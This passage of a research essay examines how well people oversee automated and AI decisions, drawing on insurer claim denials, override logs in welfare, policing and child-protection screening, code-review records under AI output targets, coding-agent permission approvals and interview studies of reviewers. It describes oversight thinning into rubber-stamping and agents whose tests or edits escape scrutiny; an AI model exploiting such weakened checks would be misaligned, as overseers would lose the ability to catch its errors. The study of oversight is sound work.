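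These points matter for how much harm the system does. A patient whose claim is denied has at least had the test, unlike someone who has to leave a nursing home. But the 94% doesn't show whether the other 6% of decisions were right, or whether anyone examined them. The software pays the 94% automatically, so every claim that reaches a doctor through PxDx is a proposed denial. If the same percentages applied in the two months that ProPublica described, the software processed about five million claims to produce the 300,000 denials that doctors signed.

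The same reporting describes a case in which reading the patient's file could have informed the decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

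Because PxDx applies fixed rules, Cigna could find many such errors without having a doctor read every file. The same pair of codes always produces the same result, so experts could examine a sample of files for each common mismatch and correct the list where it is wrong. This would be harder with a system like nH Predict, whose errors may differ from patient to patient.

### When careful review costs more than it saves

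Cigna's own estimates suggest that it would not have paid for the extra time its doctors needed to review each case carefully. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx. Staff estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had until then paid for the nerve test without review, and it went on to add the test to the PxDx list.

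For claims this small, Cigna's realistic alternatives were to pay or refuse them without reading the files. A rule requiring doctors to read each file might well have led Cigna to pay more claims automatically, which would have been good for patients but wouldn't have made reviewers more engaged.

Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. According to former Cigna doctors, the PxDx figures were all denials, so a doctor could score well only by denying many claims. Cigna says that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, which could be true in the sense that nobody paid them extra for a denial. But a measure of throughput can favour one decision, even if it looks neutral, when the queue contains only cases the system has selected for that decision.

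In 2024, Debby Day, a medical director who had left Cigna in 2022, gave reporters a fuller account of working under such measures. She mostly handled cases that a nurse had recommended denying, so her job was comparable to reviewing AI recommendations, except that a person made them. Day said that she read records and looked up research before deciding, and that her managers warned her she could lose her job if she didn't work faster. A monthly dashboard ranked the doctors by output. She said some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on. Cigna replied that it expects thorough, independent reviews and doesn't allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

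Day's experience is better evidence on throughput targets than the 1.2-second figure, because she could open the file and chose to. The doctors who signed PxDx denials in batches apparently had nothing in front of them to read, so more time alone would have achieved little. Day's account is one former employee's side of a dispute with her employer, but it fits the theory that people neglect what nobody measures. The colleagues she describes, like the hurried patent examiners, chose the decision that took the least work.

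### How far the cases can be trusted

Reporters and lawyers look for people a system has harmed, and find them even when the system is mostly right. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. If 1% of those denials were wrong, that would be 32,000 wrong denials, far more than the eight plaintiffs named in the Lokken complaint. Former employees who speak to the press are also likely to be unhappier than those who stayed.

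Longer nursing home stays aren't always better. STAT's reporters note that nursing homes had increased their profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, and that many experts think such patients often do better at home. Some of the extra days that naviHealth's target discouraged were probably unnecessary, but we can't tell how many without independent assessments of the patients.

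Neither case has a proper comparison group. The Lokken plaintiffs cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth took over the management of this care in July 2019, bringing its own staff, procedures and software all at once, and the pandemic began a few months later. It is impossible to tell from the rise alone how much the target contributed, or whether the additional denials were wrong.

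The change from 3% to 1% would make a better test, because the tool was already in use. One could take patients who had reached their predicted discharge date in 2022 and 2023 and compare how often coordinators referred them to a physician. If referrals jumped when the target tightened, but did not for similar patients at an insurer without a target, that would be fairly strong evidence that the penalty changed decisions. The documents that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce might allow at least the comparison between the two years.

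It is also possible that both companies wanted the results they got. naviHealth originally sold its services by promising insurers a share of the savings. Cigna's staff acknowledged in the presentation on the nerve test that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. A company that benefits from wrong denials has little reason to give its reviewers more time or authority, or to find out how often they are wrong. These cases are therefore poor evidence about employers who want to catch errors but have set up the job badly.

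### Legal requirements for a physician's review

Cigna needed a doctor's signature on claims its software had marked for refusal because many states required a doctor to review medical denials. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would struggle to comply with the state's rules if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software".

California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make that decision after considering the patient's own clinical history. It sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't restrict the targets an insurer may set for its reviewers.

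## What logs of deployed AI systems show about overriding

Leaks and lawsuits revealed some of the two insurers' internal rules but few records of individual decisions. Some public agencies and software companies have let researchers study such records directly. These logs can cover years of real work. They usually contain the system's output and the person's decision for every case, but they seldom show whether the output was right.

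Without that, a low override rate has at least three possible explanations. The outputs may be good, reviewers may not be checking them, or reviewers may notice errors and keep quiet because overriding costs them too much. Here are three invented offices that each handle 1,000 outputs and override ten of them:

| | Good outputs | Unchecked outputs | Costly overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 200 | 200 |
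| Files opened | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors noticed | 8 | 8 | 160 |
| Errors overridden | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Rechecking a random sample of approvals would identify the first office, where about 0.2% of approved outputs are wrong, compared with 19% in the other two. Records of which files people opened would then distinguish the second office from the third, unless reviewers open files without reading them. To confirm that people in the third office are holding back doubts, a manager could drop the override paperwork for a month and see whether overrides rise, or let reviewers record doubts without consequences for themselves.

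### Poland and Spain

In Poland, employment advisers changed well under 1% of the categories that the profiling algorithm gave to job seekers. It is hard to believe that the algorithm was accurate enough to explain this, since it sorted all job seekers into three groups. If advisers caught 80% of its errors, fewer than 1.25% of the categories would have been wrong. Nobody recorded how much support each person really needed, so it is also unclear what would count as a wrong category.

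Both other explanations are plausible, given the advisers' heavy workloads and some managers' hostility to overrides. Comparing offices with similar workloads but different managers would help to distinguish them. If advisers rarely overrode the algorithm even where managers allowed it, fear of the manager can't have been the main reason. Poland stopped using the system in 2019, so this could only be checked in old records.

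Spanish police officers kept about 95% of VioGén's risk scores, but they still changed scores at least five times as often as the Polish advisers changed categories. The 95% figure does not show how long officers spent on each score or how much effort or risk changing one involved.

Police learn about some later attacks, so in principle researchers could compare the scores with what happened. But a high score followed by no attack may have been wrong, or may have led to protection that worked. A better test would compare women with the same score from the algorithm, to see whether attacks were more common among those whose score an officer had raised. If they were, the officers had probably noticed something the algorithm missed. If they weren't, the extra protection might have prevented some attacks.

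### A computing fault in Allegheny County

The most informative log comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict whether a child will be reported again or removed from home. If any child in the report scores 18 or more for risk of removal, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor can still screen it out.

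For more than a year, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures. The effect was similar to deliberately adding errors to the queue. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. It excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 reports where workers had a choice.

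Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which shows that they weren't simply following the score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They also screened in reports that should have carried the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. In most score ranges, they screened in these reports about as often as reports with correct scores. The difference was clear only at the top of the scale. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the flags that appeared by mistake, so they still investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged families. In a longer paper with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) describe a slight automation bias where overriding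 needed a supervisor's approval.

By the definition used here, the workers were engaged, because their decisions depended on whether the score was right. But they may not have noticed that any score was wrong. The fault distorted inputs to the score, such as a family's history with child welfare, and workers could look up the true history. A worker who relied mainly on the records and gave the score little weight would have corrected many errors without noticing them. This wouldn't help if the records themselves were wrong.

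The log also contains some evidence about the families. Among screened-in reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. Investigators didn't see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), so they can't have been following it. But the same family history may have influenced both them and the hotline workers, and nobody investigated the reports that workers screened out.

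### What made overriding possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. The workers could see the details of the call and hundreds of items of county data, and they had time to look at them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, though this advantage may not last. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the office in 2021 for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and only four of the nine call screeners said they had ever worked there without the tool.

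The order of work may have helped too. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) write that call screeners assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool. Forming a view first gave little protection in the experiments with physicians and students, but those participants often had no further evidence to consult when they disagreed with the AI. The Allegheny workers had further evidence and could also ask a nearby colleague.

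Some of that evidence was not among the tool's inputs. Cheng and colleagues watched a call screener handle a report about a child who was already in custody. The tool gave the family a score of 20, which the screener attributed largely to the family's long history with public services. The screener wanted to screen the report out because investigating the family would achieve nothing while the child was locked up.

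Supervisors made the final decision on every report, so requiring their approval to override a mandatory flag mainly meant that they also had to document their reasons. That is a smaller burden than having to take the case to someone who would otherwise never see it.

Even so, overriding brought extra work and scrutiny. Supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that writing the explanations was tedious and that they rarely heard whether anyone had read them. An internal analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings, and some workers said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment because they thought they had been overriding too often. These interviews took place about three years after the period the logs cover, so the pressure may have grown by then. If it already existed during that period, it reduced overriding but did not come close to stopping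 it.

Limited capacity might also explain some of the overrides. The county screened in about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. But the mandatory flags covered only about 29% of children, according to Cheng and colleagues, so the county could have investigated every flagged case and chose to use some of its capacity on other families.

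Estimates of how often supervisors overrode the flag vary with the counting method. The county's figure for December 2016 to November 2018 is 39%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found 34% for the flags that workers actually saw up to the end of 2017, while Cheng and colleagues, who counted children and used the corrected scores, found 21%. All three are far above the Polish rate, but organisations should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from smaller differences between published rates.

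### Whether the overrides were right

The fault shows when the tool departed from its own formula, but not when the formula was wrong about a family, which is what matters to the child. Cheng and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. They counted screening in as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and screening out as correct if neither happened.

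At first the tool alone appeared more accurate than the workers, at 51.0% against 46.5%. The county then sent better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, found that the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%. They concluded that neither result clearly shows whether the tool or the workers are more accurate.

Even perfect data wouldn't have shown whether a decision was right, because the decision affects the outcome used to judge it. An investigation can lead to a child's removal or bring help that prevents another report. Workers also cared more about a child's immediate safety than about what might happen over two years.

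The finding about race held up better in the corrected data. The hypothetical policy had a screen-in rate of 67.9% for Black children and 50.0% for white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers' rates were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Some workers said they deliberately took into account the tool's reliance on records of poverty and contact with public services, which Black families are more likely to have.

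The gap could have shrunk without careful review. If workers had replaced six in ten of the tool's recommendations with a coin toss, it would also have fallen to about seven points. The fault is better evidence of careful review, because workers tossing coins would have overridden mistaken flags no more often than correct ones.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores were smaller when workers had access to an algorithm. Because the experiment tested access to the tool, it doesn't show whether workers were right when they disagreed with it.

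### Code that nobody comments on

Software companies keep unusually complete logs of changes to their code. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague traditionally reviews it before it is added. The log records who wrote the change, who approved it and whether they commented, and whether anyone later undid it (a "revert").

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

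The number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
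| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

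Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this when an employer sets a target for output and none for scrutiny. But the company also chose to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found nothing to say, and the log doesn't show how long they spent reading.

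Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also attracted about 9% more human comments after the target was announced, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Workload therefore looks like a better explanation for the thinner review than automation bias. This conclusion is tentative because the company may have labelled changes inconsistently, and AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

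The most reassuring result is that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers would probably have undone more changes if reviewers had been letting through many more serious bugs. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reverts are a poor measure of errors, though. A revert happens only if someone notices a bug and decides to undo the change rather than fix it in a new one or leave it. Code that works today but is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues therefore rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The AI's code may have been good, its AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the errors may still be in the code. A careful second review of a random sample of silent approvals would help greatly in deciding between these explanations.

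Evidence from public code is less clear about whether AI-written changes get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. About 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among people who operate fleets of AI agents, the review rate dropped below 30%, but it had been only about 50% for this group before such agents came into use.

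### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, such as before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve most of these requests. This high approval rate could have the same three explanations as a low override rate, although refusing a request usually causes a programmer little more than a delay.

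Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, favours the second explanation. He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to start well but soon do a poor job, and compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to false alarms (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). This is an informed opinion, not a finding from logs, and Hembree points out that Amazon would sell more AI agents if customers dropped the approval step.

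Anthropic's figures partly fit this picture. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupt it more, which suggests they are still paying attention. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, or, in Baum and Laux's terms, from being a gate to being a switch. A count of refused requests alone would leave out these interruptions and suggest that experienced users exercise less oversight.

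Interruption rates alone don't show whether experienced users catch more errors. A user may interrupt to stop the agent from deleting the wrong file, or just to add a detail they forgot to mention. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people for whom it works badly may give up before they become experienced. To compare the two ways of working, someone would have to identify the harmful actions independently and measure what share of them each group stopped in time.

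## Interviews and long studies of people who review AI

A log can record that someone approved an output without opening the file, but not whether they were bored, rushed or afraid to object. To find out, researchers have to ask reviewers or watch them work. But reviewers can't report errors they never noticed. The following studies help to explain why people check less, and they found problems that performance figures missed. None of them measured hit rates, so they can't show that better conditions led anyone to catch more errors.

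### Eight tutors and a chat assistant

Faas and colleagues (2026) followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course in Germany for three months. The course's 159 students worked on exercises with an AI chat assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

The tutors had less power than a loan reviewer. Students had already seen the assistant's answers by the time a tutor read them. The feedback didn't go straight into the system either, because the lecturer first wanted to see how good it was.

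One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings. The researchers also gave out four questionnaires and ran workshops after six and twelve weeks, in which tutors reflected individually on their experiences and then discussed them in groups of four. No researcher was on the team running the course, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain.

Six tutors in the first workshop and all eight in the second described the work as repetitive. Seven in the first and all eight in the second said they couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference. They had fewer complaints about the workload or their freedom. One tutor objected to the task being "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", rather than to the time it took. A manageable workload and freedom in how they worked were evidently not enough to make the work feel worthwhile.

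In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued it |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Several valued the contact with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | One tutor valued it but wanted comments more often |
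| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who couldn't reply | Some found it a more direct way to intervene |
| New instructions for the assistant | Turned recurring points from the tutors' feedback into changes in its behaviour | Tutors wanted this to happen continuously |

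The filter let tutors pick the conversations that interested them, which made the work more varied. But they might skip dull conversations that contain serious errors. An organisation could assign part of each reviewer's queue at random and let the reviewer choose the rest.

Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, so peer sharing met an existing need. Yet on the questionnaire, all but one rated the task as relational as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact made tutors notice how little they had. The ratings may also reflect the questionnaire's design, which used only two questions to measure how relational the task was. One asked whether the tutor's work was likely to affect other people's lives significantly, and talking to colleagues wouldn't change the answer.

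Scores for mastery, which covered feedback and clear goals, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. This is encouraging, but the tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, and because they got all six changes at once, the scores can't show which changes helped.

### A doubt that a new screen could not remove

After the changes, tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that this is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". To have a sense of impact, overseers need to see their interventions change how the system behaves and see how that change affects people. An interface can show these effects only if they occur.

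The tutors' situation supports this conclusion. For the first eight weeks, their feedback had no effect on the assistant. The assistant then changed once, mainly to give shorter explanations and hints that revealed less, and later feedback had no effect. The tutors' doubts were largely correct, so an interface that reassured them would have misled them.

A loan reviewer whose overrides always take effect can see that they matter, but may never learn whether they were good decisions. Outcome feedback, as tested in the experiments on AI advice, would provide that information. The tutors lacked information about both the effect and the quality of their decisions.

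Tutors expected the repetition to be easier to bear if the assistant were updated every week or two and they were shown what had changed. The study didn't test this, and it might have gone badly because the tutors' feedback was inconsistent. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and judging it the opposite way in another. Nobody had settled how the assistant should behave, for instance how much of a solution it should give away.

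Faas and colleagues argue that someone, such as the teaching team, has to set that standard and take responsibility for it. Software could combine the tutors' conflicting views, but choosing how to combine them is itself a decision about what the assistant should do. Seeded cases would also need a standard, because someone has to decide what counts as an error before planting one.

### Checking everything

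Unlike the tutors, who could skip most conversations, participants in an earlier study by Faas and colleagues felt they had to check everything. Twelve psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading every answer themselves. Afterwards, participants described feeling useless, bored or stressed. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the job in their free time.

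This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it may not last. The participants had little or no experience grading with AI, and the study did not follow them into a second month.

After reflecting on the task, participants proposed checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students just below the pass mark. Each rule would miss some errors. One participant looked for marks that were too generous, because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might unfairly fail, and had a more positive experience. If reviewers come to focus on the corrections they enjoy making, errors in the students' favour are likely to go uncorrected.

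Two groups designed a screen with a single button to finish the whole task and no accept or reject decision for each test. They wanted to make clear that their job was to oversee the AI, not to mark the tests again. But the button would also approve tests that nobody had opened. If a British university used this design for marks that significantly affect students, it could fall short of the ICO's draft guidance, which expects a person to be involved in every such decision.

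### Too much to read

Software developers face the same choice at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers complained about the volume of code and found it harder to understand than code they had written themselves. They also had to reread everything whenever they asked for a correction, because the agent might have changed other parts. In the checking model, this rereading raises k, the burden of overriding the AI, even if no manager minds the objection.

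The developers had come to rely on four shortcuts. They judged the agent's plan instead of its code, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

Some of the shortcuts are much better than others. A good test fails when the code is wrong, so relying on it can count as engagement. But some developers had the agent write the tests, so the same misunderstanding could end up in both the code and the tests. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is riskier. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That review would look thorough in a log of files opened and time spent.

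Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues who had to make decisions in meetings relied on this developer to know exactly how the code worked. This fits the laboratory finding that people think more carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision. Developers were happy to give agents much more freedom on prototypes, where little depended on the result.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most were experienced, had generous resources and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Developers with less experience or longer tasks may find review harder.

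In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a 2026 article from Victoria University of Wellington, Tate and Yang describe a similar overload among experts who review AI-generated reports and proposals. They estimate that drafting used to take about 80% of the effort and reviewing 20%, and that these shares have reversed.

The reversal can happen without giving reviewers more to do. Suppose a report once took 40 hours to write and 10 to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, reviewing becomes 95% of the work, but it still takes 10 hours. Reviewers become overloaded only if there are more reports or the drafts are worse, and Tate and Yang describe both. Staff use AI to produce reports on subjects they know little about, and experts then have to remove invented claims and rewrite the text. When the experts can't keep up, they sometimes "let it go". If they resign, their replacements may be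 junior staff who are more inclined to trust the AI.

Tate and Yang base this on an industry panel for business students and conversations with organisations, and give no sample size or interview method. Their account plausibly explains how overload could lead to rubber-stamping, but it can't show how common this is. The software company's pull-request logs are better evidence that the volume of work can outgrow the number of reviewers.

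A larger survey suggests that time is only part of the problem. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of tasks for which 319 people had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. According to PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools*, 83 participants said that trust in or reliance on AI discouraged them from thinking critically, and 44 said that time pressure did.

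These figures are 26% and 14% of the sample, but they come from answers in people's own words, so others may have felt the same pressures without mentioning them. Confidence in the AI may also have been justified for many of the tasks. Most participants were presumably checking work they had asked the AI to do, which may be why Lee and colleagues don't list fear of blame or a lack of authority among the main barriers. People assigned to review AI outputs might give different answers.

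### A year of approving radiation plans

Surveys and single interviews can't show how people change as they get used to a system. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators at a North American hospital system. An AI had begun proposing radiation doses for cancer patients, and staff could adjust its proposals. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched participants think aloud as they worked.

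The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But some staff felt they were approving too quickly, and one senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers observed a planner who used to prepare three or four alternatives by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning without the AI.

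Preparing fewer alternatives isn't necessarily a mistake if the AI's first plan is good, and some doctors still ignored the AI in unusual cases. The reported loss of skill is more worrying because the hospital wouldn't see it in its figures until the AI failed or went offline. A proper test would time the same planners working on similar cases without the AI, once before it is introduced and again a year later. Specialists would then judge the plans without knowing when each was made.

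Some staff found ways to stay in practice. One made a plan without the AI at least once a week, and a physicist had colleagues bet each week on what the AI would propose. Another clinician reviewed a case without the AI after three instant approvals in a row.

During the year, the researchers also added a display showing who had made earlier treatment decisions, when and why, including cases where colleagues had overridden the AI. Staff said they learned from it where the AI tended to fail, and that it made them notice their own quick approvals. No comparable group worked without the display, so these reports don't show that it improved decisions.

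Managers couldn't see these records, and the hospital kept them out of performance measures. In Allegheny County, by contrast, where an analytics team monitored override rates, some workers held back objections. Making overrides visible may therefore encourage or discourage overriding, depending on who can see them.

### Responsibility without time or authority

Penalties for overriding the AI also came up in the hospital workshops. An administrator said that anyone held responsible when the AI fails needs "veto power without retaliation". Ehsan and colleagues turned this into a question for organisations about how staff can override the AI or shut it off without being penalised. The remark shows that authority matters to people who oversee AI, but it doesn't show how often fear stops them from objecting, because the administrator was asking for protection rather than describing a punishment.

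Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 British social workers from 17 local authorities about AI tools that transcribe and summarise their conversations. The social workers took full responsibility for the tools' output but disagreed about how much oversight it needed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* reports that some spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours. The same article says employers should protect the time the tools save so that social workers can use it for review.

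The local authorities focused their evaluations of the tools on efficiency. By that measure, a tool looks better when a social worker signs its summary after two minutes than when they spend hours correcting it, whether or not the summary is right.
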